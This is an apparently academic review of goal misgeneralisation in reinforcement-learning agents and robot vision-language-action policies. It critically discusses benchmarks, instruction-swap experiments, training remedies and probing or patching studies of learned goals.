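Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training levels that distinguish the intended goal from a simpler substitute, from 0.001% to 10%. They used three mazes: one where the cheese was usually in the corner, one where it was usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. With standard training on randomly drawn levels, agents pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every environment.

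Their theory explains why a few revealing levels may not be enough. Suppose that training reliably finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. In the room with two squares, a policy that follows f₂ everywhere loses only α, so training could end with that policy if α is no larger than ε.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, the best possible reward on a level minus the reward the agent gets. An agent that follows f₂ has a regret of 0 in the usual room and 1 in the room with the squares reversed. A program that selects for high regret will keep choosing the reversed room until the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels.

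Regret-based training prevented misgeneralisation in the corner maze when only 1% of levels were revealing. It was less reliable with keys and chests, where one version did worse than standard training because its estimate of the maximum possible reward was inaccurate. The approach also needs a reward that is correct in the revealing levels, and a way to find or create those levels.

An agent's earlier training can influence which goal it learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most then trained on a second object. They then tested the agents in mazes with two objects, a choice the agents had never faced in training, using 276 pairs of objects and 100 episodes for each pair. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would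 reach more often in 89.7% of the pairs held back from fitting the scores.

The agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents learned less about the second goal's new features. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order could leave an agent with different preferences.

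Experiments with language models provide similar evidence. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents about how they should behave and why, before fine-tuning them on examples of the behaviour. In a demonstration published by Anthropic, two models had identical fine-tuning on preferences about cheese. One had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Each model generalised to the value in its own documents. Such effects may not last, since in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which used different documents, they tended to disappear after further training in reasoning.

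### Internalised objectives and pointers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* describes an alternative to internalising the training objective. A system could learn about the training objective from its inputs, and its own objective could be a pointer to whatever it has learned. New information about the training objective would then change what the system pursues, whereas a system that had internalised the objective would have no reason to change.

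The paper distinguishes pointers from fixed goals when discussing training objectives, but the distinction also applies to individual instructions. Suppose people nearly always tell a kitchen robot to put the dirty dishes in the dishwasher. The robot could learn the pointer "do what I was told" or the fixed goal "dirty dishes belong in the dishwasher". If someone tells it to leave the dishes because a guest is still eating, a robot with the pointer leaves them, while a robot with the fixed goal clears the table. The robot with the fixed goal may still represent the instruction accurately.

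Arghal and colleagues suspect a conflict of this kind in a language model that was drawn to a useless key, perhaps because keys in games usually lead to progress.

One argument in the paper for pointers is that they take less information to specify, because the input supplies the details. But a pointer is useful only if the system already has a good model of what it should point to, which pretraining may supply. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* tentatively suggests that training may favour values that are common in the pretraining text, because the system then only has to learn a pointer to something it already represents. Varied instructions should also favour pointers, since no single fixed goal fits them all.

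A pointer can also refer to the wrong thing. For example, f₂ depends on the instruction, but it uses the colour word to look up a place instead of an object. When instructions are clear and judges are careful, an agent would act the same way whether it followed the literal words or the speaker's intention, or sought the approval of whoever gives the reward.

The paper describes its analysis as speculative. It concerns systems that search internally for actions that score well under an explicitly represented objective, but a policy can follow instructions without such a search.

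### Objections to attributing goals

It may be misleading to say that these networks have goals. Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by defining goals through behaviour. Under their definition, an agent has a goal in some setting if we can view what it does there as performing a task well. This requires no internal representation of the goal, but several goals can fit the same behaviour. The definition also means that an experiment like CoinRun provides no direct evidence of a latent goal.

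Different parts of a single agent can suggest different goals. Langosco and colleagues' agents had an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps to train the actor. When the researchers let agents pass through the wall at the end of the level, the actor went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. Only the actor determines what the agent does after training, so "move right" fairly describes the behaviour, but a researcher who looked for the goal in the critic would have misidentified it.

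An apparent goal may also reflect only a small detail of the agent's perception. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the preference for colour over shape and traced it to the colour channel (red, green or blue) through which the agent had learned to detect its target. Brown and Young's agents, by contrast, tended to generalise by shape more than by colour. A description such as "it wants yellow things" would be a poor guide to how a slightly different agent behaves.

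Langosco and colleagues tried to test whether an agent is pursuing a goal by estimating the probability that it was heading for some goal rather than following an arbitrary rule for moving, given its path. In a small grid world, this probability was over 99.9% for an agent that competently went to the wrong place and about 7% for one that got stuck. This answers the objection that any behaviour could count as pursuing a goal. However, the method needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical to compute in larger worlds.

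None of these objections removes the practical problem. Whether or not f₁ and f₂ count as goals, the robot gets the same reward in training with either one, but later goes to different places depending on which it has.

### When the scene gives the task away

*LangForce* trained a robot policy with the instructions hidden to measure how well a policy can do from the scene alone. The scores are success rates in per cent.

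| Test | With instructions | Instructions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| RoboCasa, 24 household tasks | 47.8 | 44.7 |

Only the Goal suite has several tasks in the same scene. The other rows show that a policy could do well while ignoring its instructions, but they don't show that ordinary policies ignore them. The policy trained with instructions evidently used them in the Goal suite.

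*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* point out that a policy that does not use language is also simpler than one that does. *APT* argues that gradient descent is therefore biased towards the simpler policy. That is plausible, but *APT* proves only that the difference in training loss between the two policies is small.

A robot's surroundings can also come to reveal its task partway through an episode. *Escaping the instruction blackhole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) measured how far a changed instruction moves a robot's action towards the new task, on a scale where 0 means not at all and values near 1 mean almost completely. For the policies π0 and π0.5, the effect was 0.89 and 0.93 at the start of an episode but 0.41 and 0.01 by step 20, although their attention to the instruction hardly changed. By then, a probe could identify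 the task from visual features computed without the instruction, with 69% to 84% accuracy where chance was 10%. The robot's own progress had made the instruction redundant, much as an agent's position in the left arm of the T-maze reveals where it is going. If the person changes the instruction at that point, the robot may not switch to the new task.

The information bottleneck runs into difficulty when the scene predicts the task. This is an inference from Goyal and colleagues' objective, which subtracts β times the goal information from the reward. The claim does not appear in their paper or in *LangForce*.

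Suppose two tasks are possible in a scene. People usually ask for one of them, but in a share α of episodes they ask for the other. A policy that always does the usual task earns 1 − α and uses no goal information. A policy that follows the instruction earns 1, but its actions carry H(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α) bits about the goal. With β = 0.2, the scores after the penalty are:

| Unusual instructions (α) | Score if it ignores the instruction | Information needed to follow it | Score if it follows the instruction |
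|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0 bits | 1.000 |
| 2% | 0.980 | 0.14 bits | 0.972 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.47 bits | 0.906 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 1 bit | 0.800 |

Without the penalty, following the instruction would score higher in every row but the first. With the penalty, ignoring the instruction scores higher when only 2% of instructions are unusual. A penalty that teaches useful habits when goals vary could therefore teach an agent to ignore instructions when goals rarely vary.

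The size of the effect depends on β. At α = 2%, following the instruction scores higher than ignoring it if β is below about 0.14. The calculation doesn't apply directly to a narrow layer like the one León and colleagues used, because that layer has no such penalty. An experiment that varied both α and β would test the inference.

### How LangForce trains a policy to use the instruction

To make actions carry more information about instructions, *LangForce* starts from this identity for an image v, an instruction ℓ and an action a:

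log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

The left side is positive when the action is more likely under this instruction than in this scene generally. The right side expresses the same quantity as how much better we can guess the instruction after seeing the action.

The method adds 64 learned tokens to the input of a vision-language model, and only the activations at those tokens reach the part of the network that produces actions. Each token can read only what comes before it. During training, the network processes every example in two orders:

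- image, learned tokens, instruction, so that the learned tokens have access only to the image
- image, instruction, learned tokens, so that they have access to both

The training loss is

L = 0.7 L_both + 0.3 L_image − 0.1 L_ratio.

L_both and L_image are the errors in predicting the demonstrator's action with and without the instruction. L_ratio compares how well the model predicts the instruction's words when the learned tokens precede them with how well it predicts them from the image alone. Training treats the image-only prediction as fixed because the model could otherwise increase the ratio by making that prediction worse. When the robot acts, it uses only the order that includes the instruction.

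L_ratio doesn't quite implement the identity because it uses the order in which the learned tokens depend only on the image. The tokens therefore can't contain any information about the instruction beyond what is in the image. The term may help them pick out relevant parts of the scene, but it doesn't measure how much the action depends on the instruction.

The method did improve performance. On SimplerEnv, which has four simulated manipulation tasks, the original policy succeeded in 55.2% of attempts, the policy with the learned tokens in 57.5%, and the full method in 66.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from the training loss rather than from the narrow connection. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. On a real robot arm, the method moved the correct vegetable in 97 of 120 attempts, compared with 71 for the original policy. With a block whose colour did not appear in training,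 the method succeeded in 9 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 for the original policy and 7 for π0.5.

These tests measure success, which better perception or movement could also improve. They don't check whether the robot changes its behavior when the instruction changes. *LangForce* itself says the more fundamental solution is to collect more ambiguous data, with several possible tasks in the same scene. Collecting such data would raise α in the calculation above.

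## Changing the instruction in a fixed scene

In *LangForce*, a policy trained without instructions did almost as well on 24 household tasks as one trained with them. Policies trained with instructions might still rely on them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) removed the instruction from three such policies at test time. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0.

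Success on a familiar task can't show that the instruction set the goal. A robot that puts the ketchup in the basket when asked may have followed the request, or it may have recognised a scene in which it always fetched ketchup. Researchers can distinguish these explanations with an instruction swap, in which they keep the scene the same but ask for the milk. A policy that follows the instruction goes for the milk, while one that takes its task from the scene still goes for the ketchup.

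If the robot does neither the new task nor the old one, we learn little, because it may be unable to pick up the milk. A good swap test therefore uses a new instruction the robot is able to carry out, and records both the new behaviour and the old. Swaps also limit how well a policy can do by ignoring language. If a test includes each of k tasks equally often in the same scene, such a policy can succeed at most 1/k of the time, as Hou and Zhao (2026) point out in *LangGap*.

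### Asking for another object

Jiang and colleagues ran swaps on four policies. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are vision-language-action policies. FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change.

In the LIBERO-Object suite, every instruction has the form "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", with a different object each time. Each of the ten scenes contains the object that the policy learned to fetch there and five others. All six are visible, within reach, and present in the training data. The researchers replaced the original object's name with another object's, so the destination and the type of movement stayed the same. They also tested the two vision-language-action policies on a real robot in six scenes.

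In the table, a robot "went for" an object if it made a committed approach or tried to pick it up. All figures are percentages of trials.

| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object | Completed requested task | Went for original object | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
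| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

In simulation, π0.5 rarely went for the newly requested object, but when it did, it completed the task about 88% of the time, compared with 80% when it went for the original one. Lack of skill therefore doesn't explain why it rarely followed the new request. Learning to predict future images didn't help, since both world-action models followed the new request in less than 2% of trials.

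### Nonsense instructions

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the policies were ignoring language altogether. In one test, they replaced nouns in the instruction with random ones. In the other, they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, such as "The rusty trophy is resting next to the volcano." The table shows how often each policy still completed the original task, with the result of the swap for comparison.

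| Suite | Instruction | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Original | 98.2 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Object | Random nouns | 96.6 | 94.4 | 92.6 | 83.4 |
| Object | Random sentence | 64.9 | 52.8 | 87.0 | 49.2 |
| Object | Request for another object | 69.5 | 90.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| Goal | Original | 98.0 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| Goal | Random nouns | 81.5 | 75.2 | 49.0 | 61.4 |
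| Goal | Random sentence | 11.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 12.0 |

Random sentences lowered success in every suite, most of all in the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene, so the policies do respond to language. But a policy can respond to an instruction without following it. In the Object suite, all four policies completed the original task more often when asked for a different object than when given a random sentence, although the difference was small for π0.5. A random sentence may disrupt a policy's movements in general, while a request for another object, such as milk, may resemble the training instructions closely enough that the policy still performs the original task.

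The swaps are much better evidence than the random-noun test that the policies disregard the object's name. For the random-noun test, Jiang and colleagues searched the LIBERO instructions for 45 words to replace. Their list includes "basket" but not "ketchup", "milk", "soup", "dressing" or "juice", so five of the ten objects in the Object suite apparently kept their names. The small drops on that suite therefore don't show that the policies disregard the name.

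The researchers also converted the activations at each layer into provisional action predictions and measured how much these changed with the instruction. Random sentences generally changed them most, followed by requests for another object in the scene and then by nouns for things not in the scene. This again shows that the policies are sensitive to language, although the evidence comes from one successful run per policy. The researchers also measured only the size of the change, not whether the predicted action moved towards the requested object.

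### What the probes recovered

The title of Jiang and colleagues' paper, *Encoded but Not in Control*, is based largely on their probes. They paired each of the ten simulated scenes and six real scenes with six requests, giving 60 simulated cases and 36 real ones. For each case, they averaged the activations over the instruction's words at every layer they analysed. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the requested object from these averages. The classifier was almost perfect on held-out cases for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning.

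This test is easy to pass because the instructions differ only in the object's name, so even the word embeddings, before any processing, would be enough to tell "ketchup" from "milk". Each simulated object was also requested in six different scenes, so the probe would usually have been trained on the same sentence as a held-out case, paired with another scene. The result doesn't show that the network had connected the name to an object in view, which a latent goal requires.

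A harder test would vary the same object's position across scenes and require the probe to predict where the requested object is. The probe could also read the activations that directly produce the action instead of those at the instruction's words. If such a probe succeeded while the robot still went for the wrong object, "encoded but not in control" would fairly describe the goal as well as the word.

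A second set of probes identified the scene almost perfectly from the same activations. This is more surprising, because the wording alone doesn't identify the scene, so information from the images must have reached the activations at the instruction's words. The network therefore combines language and vision there, but the probes don't show whether the combination includes anything like "the milk is on the left".

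### Attention and the shift towards scenes

To investigate why the name has so little effect, Jiang and colleagues first estimated how much each kind of input contributes, through attention, to the part of the network that generates actions. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0 (a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots) and 9.7% on the real robot. For GR00T N1.7, it was 18.5% to 23.4% on LIBERO, about 12% on RoboTwin 2.0 and 13.5% on the real robot. Images or the robot's own state contributed more.

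The instruction's small share does not explain the failure. Choosing one of six objects takes at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, so the instruction could determine the choice while contributing little to the details of the movement. The share also doesn't show how much the behaviour depends on language. It hardly varied for π0.5 within LIBERO, yet giving that policy a random sentence cut its success by about a third in the Object suite and by almost nine tenths in the Goal suite. On RoboTwin, where the instruction's share was 1.7%, a random sentence cut success by about a third.

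In one example, when the researchers changed the request from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, attention from the words for the requested object stayed on the tomato sauce, which π0.5 picked up. This is consistent with the network failing to link the new name to the right object, but it is a single case.

Fine-tuning also changed how the activations at the instruction's words were organised. In two-dimensional maps of π0.5's activations, cases clustered by requested object before fine-tuning. Afterwards, they clustered by scene in the middle layers, while the first layer still grouped them by object. To measure the shift, Jiang and colleagues broke the activations into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation only the scene, or only the requested object, could explain:

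U_scene = R²(scene and object) − R²(object)

U_object = R²(scene and object) − R²(scene)

R² is the share of variation that a model using those labels explains. In π0.5, U_scene rose and U_object fell for all 12 components at every analysed layer from the second onwards. GR00T N1.7 showed a similar shift.

They interpret this as a move towards representations dominated by the scene, which would fit training data in which the scene predicts the task. But a useful latent goal should depend on the scene too. A representation of the requested object's location, for example, would depend on the combination of scene and object, since the milk may be on the left in one scene and on the right in another. The model behind R²(scene and object) adds a scene effect to an object effect but has no term for their combination, so much of a true latent goal would appear as unexplained variation.

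Comparing these policies with one that passes the swap test would help. If that policy's activations shifted in the same way, the shift alone could not explain the failures. Jiang and colleagues say their analysis does not establish a causal mechanism, and finding one would require editing the activations and observing what the robot does.

### LIBERO-CF and LangGap

Two earlier benchmarks showed the same failure with a wider range of requests. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF, which adds 50 new tasks to LIBERO scenes. Some involve objects that were only in the background during training, some take several steps, and others introduce objects absent from the fine-tuning data. The benchmark records both whether the gripper touches the requested object and whether the robot completes the task. The first column of figures below comes from ordinary LIBERO tasks with the instruction removed,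 and the others come from LIBERO-CF.

| Policy | Success without any instruction | Touched requested object | Completed new task | Completed training task instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.1% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0.5 | 51.7% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0 | 18.5% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |

The policies that did better without an instruction also reverted to the training task more often when given a new instruction. Three policies are too few to establish a general relationship, but we would expect this pattern if both tests measure reliance on the scene.

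In the 15 tasks with background objects, Fang and colleagues then removed the object that the robot had learned to handle in that scene. On average, the rate at which the robot touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate doubled from 20.0% to 40.0%. This supports their view that the familiar object draws the robot away from the requested one, although a less crowded scene also leaves fewer chances for error. Since the policies still failed 60% of the time, some failures in LIBERO-CF probably come from a lack of skill.

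LangGap, Hou and Zhao's benchmark, combines 40 original LIBERO tasks with 59 new ones in the same scenes, with 20 attempts at each. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 21.4% at the new ones. The new tasks change one part of the instruction at a time:

| What changed | Example | Number of tasks | Success of π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | ramekin instead of bowl | 38 | 29.3% |
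| Destination | stove instead of plate | 13 | 0% |
| Which of two similar objects | the bowl next to the plate instead of the one next to the ramekin | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action | open a drawer instead of moving a bowl | 3 | 31.7% |

The policy failed in all 260 attempts at a new destination. Hou and Zhao conclude that it ignores the part of the instruction that says where to put things. That is plausible, but LangGap measures only success, so it does not distinguish a robot that puts the bowl in the old place from one that tries the new place and fails. The other policies scored between 2.7% and 8.6% on the new tasks. These scores are even harder to interpret because those policies completed fewer than half of the original tasks.

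Exact rates vary a lot between studies. In scenes from the Object suite, π0.5 completed 5.8% of new requests in LIBERO-CF, 11.5% in Jiang and colleagues' experiment and 37.7% in LangGap. The researchers asked for different sets of objects and may have used differently trained versions of the policy. In all three studies, swaps caused a severe drop in success, but none of these percentages should be treated as a general property of π0.5.

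### Where policies do follow a swap

Policies can follow swapped instructions well if their training requires it. In the LIBERO experiment described at the start, a policy completed 97% of newly requested tasks when ten tasks had shared one scene in training. Even in LIBERO-CF, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of attempts when the object had previously been part of the background, though it completed only 34.4% of those tasks.

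*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) tests the newer policy of the same name on two requests that contradict habits in its training data. In the data, robots clearing a table put trash in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers asked for the reverse. They also asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although they had collected data only for the opposite direction. π0.7 did significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tasks.

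π0.7 can receive pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, in addition to its instruction. A separate image generator makes them from the current camera images and a description of the next step. It makes new ones when the step changes or after four seconds. The pictures therefore serve as a goal computed from both the instruction and the observation, much like LAGO's predicted subgoals. In the microwave task, they were critical for success.

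The comparison with and without pictures uses the same policy, so it is better evidence for this kind of goal than the comparison with older policies, which also differ in training data and design. However, the image generator was trained on a large amount of web data, and the benefit may come from that training rather than from expressing the goal as a picture. The microwave task also changes more than the instruction, because the food has to start in a different place.

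### Adding alternative instructions to the data

The most direct remedy is to train on several tasks in each scene. Hou and Zhao tried this with π0.5, and the gains shrank as they added tasks. Training on one new task raised success on that task from 3.75% to 90%, but a policy trained on only one task can succeed without using the instruction. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised success on the new ones from 0% to 28%. When the training set also included the other 39 original tasks, success on the same five fell to 4%. After training on 16 new tasks and all 40 original ones, the policy scored 20.4% across the whole set of new tasks, slightly below the unmodified policy's 21.4%.

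These were small training runs on a single graphics card, so they don't show that varied data fails in general. Fang and colleagues got more encouraging results on a real robot, where each scene had 20 demonstrations of its usual task. On four alternative tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with no demonstrations of those tasks, 8 of 40 with one demonstration of each, and 22 of 40 with two.

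*CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) creates alternative tasks without new demonstrations. Suppose a recording shows a robot turning right towards a hallway. A vision-language model looks at the image from just before the turn and proposes another task the robot could have done, such as "go to the door on the left", along with a simple command, "turn left". A separate policy, trained to carry out simple commands, generates the movement. The new instruction and movement are then added to the training data, paired with the original image.

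Glossop and colleagues justify the method with an inequality. With ℓ for the instruction, c for the simple command, o for the observation and a for the action,

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o).

The right-hand side is large when the data contain many different commands for the same observation and each instruction makes clear which command applies. It is zero if every observation comes with only one command. If four commands are equally common and the instruction always identifies the right one, the right-hand side is two bits, so the action must carry at least two bits about the instruction. Real data only approximate this. Human judges rated about 70% of the new labels as correct, and many of the errors were movements that would probably have ended in a collision.

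The method still roughly doubled success on 27 navigation instructions in real buildings and a park, raising it by 27 percentage points. It also doubled success when a robot arm had to pick up or move an object with other objects around. With no other objects present, the policies trained with and without the new labels did about equally well. This suggests that the labels improved the choice of task rather than the movements.

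### Strengthening the instruction's effect at run time

Fang and colleagues' counterfactual action guidance leaves the trained policy as it is. At each step, it computes one action with the instruction and one without, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without).

Suppose that without an instruction, the robot would move its gripper 10 cm to the right, towards the ketchup. A request for the milk, which is on the left, reduces this to 4 cm. With ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, the result is 10 + 1.5 × (4 − 10) = 1 cm to the right. With ω = 2, the gripper would move 2 cm to the left. The method can therefore amplify a weak response to the instruction, but if the instruction doesn't change the action at all, the term multiplied by ω is zero and the method has no effect.

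The action without an instruction can come from the same policy with its text input removed or from a second policy trained on images alone. The second option generally worked better. On LIBERO-CF, guidance with this option reduced completion of the old task more than it increased success at the new one. For π0.5, completion of the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2% of attempts, while success at the new task rose from 13.2% to 21.7% and the rate of touching the requested object rose from 30.8% to 46.3%. For π0, completion of the old task fell from 45.0% to 25.8%, but success at the new one barely changed, from 9.6% to 10.4%.

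On the real robot, guidance raised the average success rate of π0.5 by 17.2 percentage points. It also worked well with extra demonstrations. On the four alternative tasks, the robot with guidance succeeded in 8 of 40 trials with no demonstrations, 20 with one demonstration of each task and 30 with two. Without guidance, it succeeded in 3, 8 and 22. Guidance requires a second computation for every action, which increased the delay from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

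### Pretraining without images

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) began by keeping the instruction fixed and changing the image, the reverse of an instruction swap. They trained a policy on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". With the matching image, 98% of its predicted movements went in the instructed direction. The share fell to 63% without an image and to 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction, below the 50% expected by chance.

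To address this, they taught the policy how instructions relate to movement before showing it any images. They cut robot recordings into 33,116 short segments, removed the images, and paired each segment with a simple description of the movement. The policy learned to predict the movement from the description and the state of the robot's joints and gripper. It then trained on ordinary demonstrations with images.

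The most relevant test uses three real tasks in which the starting scene doesn't show the goal. The robot has to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or put a drink in one of nine squares. Each policy attempted each task 20 times.

| Pretraining | Button | Book | Drink | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 15% | 40% | 38.3% |
| Segments with images | 50% | 40% | 55% | 48.3% |
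| Segments without images | 85% | 65% | 95% | 81.7% |
| Both, mixed together | 75% | 85% | 90% | 83.3% |

The second and third rows use the same segments, so the 33-point gain comes from removing the images, and it is too large to explain by chance in 60 attempts. On LIBERO, where success was already near its maximum, removing the images added less than one point. Mixing both kinds of pretraining led to only one more successful attempt than using segments without images.

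These scores don't separate choosing the right button from pressing it accurately, so some of the gain may come from better movement. Lin and colleagues also repeated their direction test on the policy after pretraining without images. It moved in the instructed direction 99% of the time, and 95% of the time when the robot state came from a movement in the opposite direction. They left images out of both tests, as they had in pretraining. They did not repeat the test with misleading images after the policy had learned to use its cameras, so it is unclear whether the policy would still follow the instruction when the image suggests something else.

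## Reading and editing goals inside trained networks

Researchers decode or edit a network's activations to find out what it computes between receiving an instruction and moving. Swapping the instruction alone doesn't reveal this.

### A map inside a language model

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, as an agent in grid worlds. The prompt contained the whole grid as text, with one symbol per cell: A for the agent, G for the goal, # for a wall and an underscore for open space. The model wrote out some reasoning and then named one move. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and from open rooms to mazes.

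The researchers recorded activations at the end of the prompt, just before the reasoning began. They trained a probe to predict what was in a cell from these activations and the cell's coordinates. Repeating the prediction for every cell produces a decoded map.

A small neural network probe classified about 70% of cells correctly. It found 83% to 99% of the true goal cells, depending on grid size, but also labelled several neighbouring cells as the goal. The cell it rated most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the real one, even on the largest grids.

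Arghal and colleagues interpret the blur around the goal as uncertainty in the model's own representation, but some of the blur may come from how they trained the probe. A grid has only one goal cell, so they repeated the rarer cell types in the training data until all types were equally common. If open cells originally outnumbered goal cells by fifty to one, a probe trained on the balanced data will label a cell "goal" rather than "open" whenever the real chance of a goal is above about 2%. It will then find nearly every goal but also mislabel many nearby cells.

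They also conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly, because a linear probe got only 39.1% of cells right on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 75.7% for the small network. But a linear probe gives each cell type c the score

w_c · h + u_c · (x, y) + b_c,

where h stands for the activations and (x, y) for the cell. Moving from one cell to another changes this score by the same amount in every grid, whatever h contains. Such a probe is badly suited to placing the goal in one cell of this grid and a different cell of the next, even if h held the goal's coordinates in the simplest possible form. A fairer test would train a linear probe to predict the coordinates themselves.

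The decoded maps fit the agent's behaviour fairly well. On average, 82.5% of its moves were optimal for the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal for the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many errors come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. However, in open space two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so a mistaken move would often suit an unrelated map too. The real grid predicted the moves better, at about 87%, so the model evidently used information that the probe missed.

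### A goal or only a map

The prompt gives G's location. Recovering that location from the activations shows that the model has kept it, but not that the model represents it as the place to reach, because the probe also decodes walls, which aren't goals.

In these grids, the target is always the cell marked G, so the probe's results would be the same whether the network represents a map of the grid or a goal. Researchers could distinguish the two by marking two cells, G and H, and changing only which one the instruction names, because this would change a representation of the goal but not a map.

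The closest thing to such a test checked whether an agent would still go for a key it no longer needed. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent always fetched the key and reached the goal. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time, though there is no figure for how often it took that route when the key was absent.

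This may be due to the association of keys with progress in games, or to the prompt. Even for grids that had no door, the prompt explained keys and doors at length and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before opening a door. Under either explanation, an object on the map can attract the agent without being its goal.

Another decoder predicted the agent's next ten moves from its activations, outputting all ten at once so that later predictions couldn't build on earlier ones. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations recorded before the reasoning, and 66.5% of the time using activations recorded afterwards. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model's choice of move is almost certain by the end of its reasoning, so the 66.5% partly reflects the decoder's limits.

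Longer plans were easier to decode from activations before the reasoning than after it. From the earlier activations, the decoder predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Routes tend to continue in the same direction, so a guess based on typical routes would beat 0.1%. The accuracy of the decoded map also fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the activations from describing the surroundings to selecting the next action. If so, a probe for the goal could fail late in the process because the network has already turned the goal into a move.

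### Putting a plan into words

A decoder can also produce sentences. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) presents Somniloquy, which describes an agent's plan in words before the agent acts. The agent is built on Dreamer, a reinforcement-learning system that learns a world model. Dreamer can run its policy inside this model to predict the sequence of latent states it will pass through. A translator network turns the sequence into a description of what the agent will do and how its surroundings will change.

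To train the translator, Barker and Leonetti wrote a program for each environment to describe events using the simulator's true state. The translator learns to produce the same description from the latent states. Training also adjusts the world model to reduce the translator's errors, which encourages latent states that are easy to translate.

They checked accuracy by translating a 16-step plan, having the agent carry it out, and comparing the translation with the program's description of what happened. They used BLEU-4, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many words and short phrases two texts share. Scores were consistently high in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and lower and more variable in a simulated kitchen.

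If the texts don't match, the translation may be wrong, or it may accurately describe a plan that went wrong because the world model made a bad prediction. This check can't distinguish the two, as Barker and Leonetti acknowledge. A good score can also be misleading, because a sentence that names the wrong object may share most of its words with the correct one.

The translation describes a plan, and the same plan can serve several goals. The translation also has no effect on the agent's next action, so it resembles a probe that outputs sentences. Barker and Leonetti did use translations to train new policies inside the frozen world model, rewarding them for reaching a state whose translation contained a phrase such as "go to the red key". After 100 updates, all four policies reached their targets in every test. But each target needed its own policy, so no single network learned to turn different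 instructions into goals.

### Patching the language model

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change GPT-OSS-20B's moves by patching. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was optimal in both. They kept only pairs that the model handled correctly, then inserted activations from one grid into the model's run on the other.

Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs. The researchers tried an early, a middle and a late layer, and patched the tokens of the whole grid, only the changed cells, or the tokens just before or after the reasoning. Patching all layers at once changed the move, but only when they patched the grid's tokens or the token immediately before the answer. As a control, they patched between grids that called for the same move, and the move stayed the same in all 144 runs.

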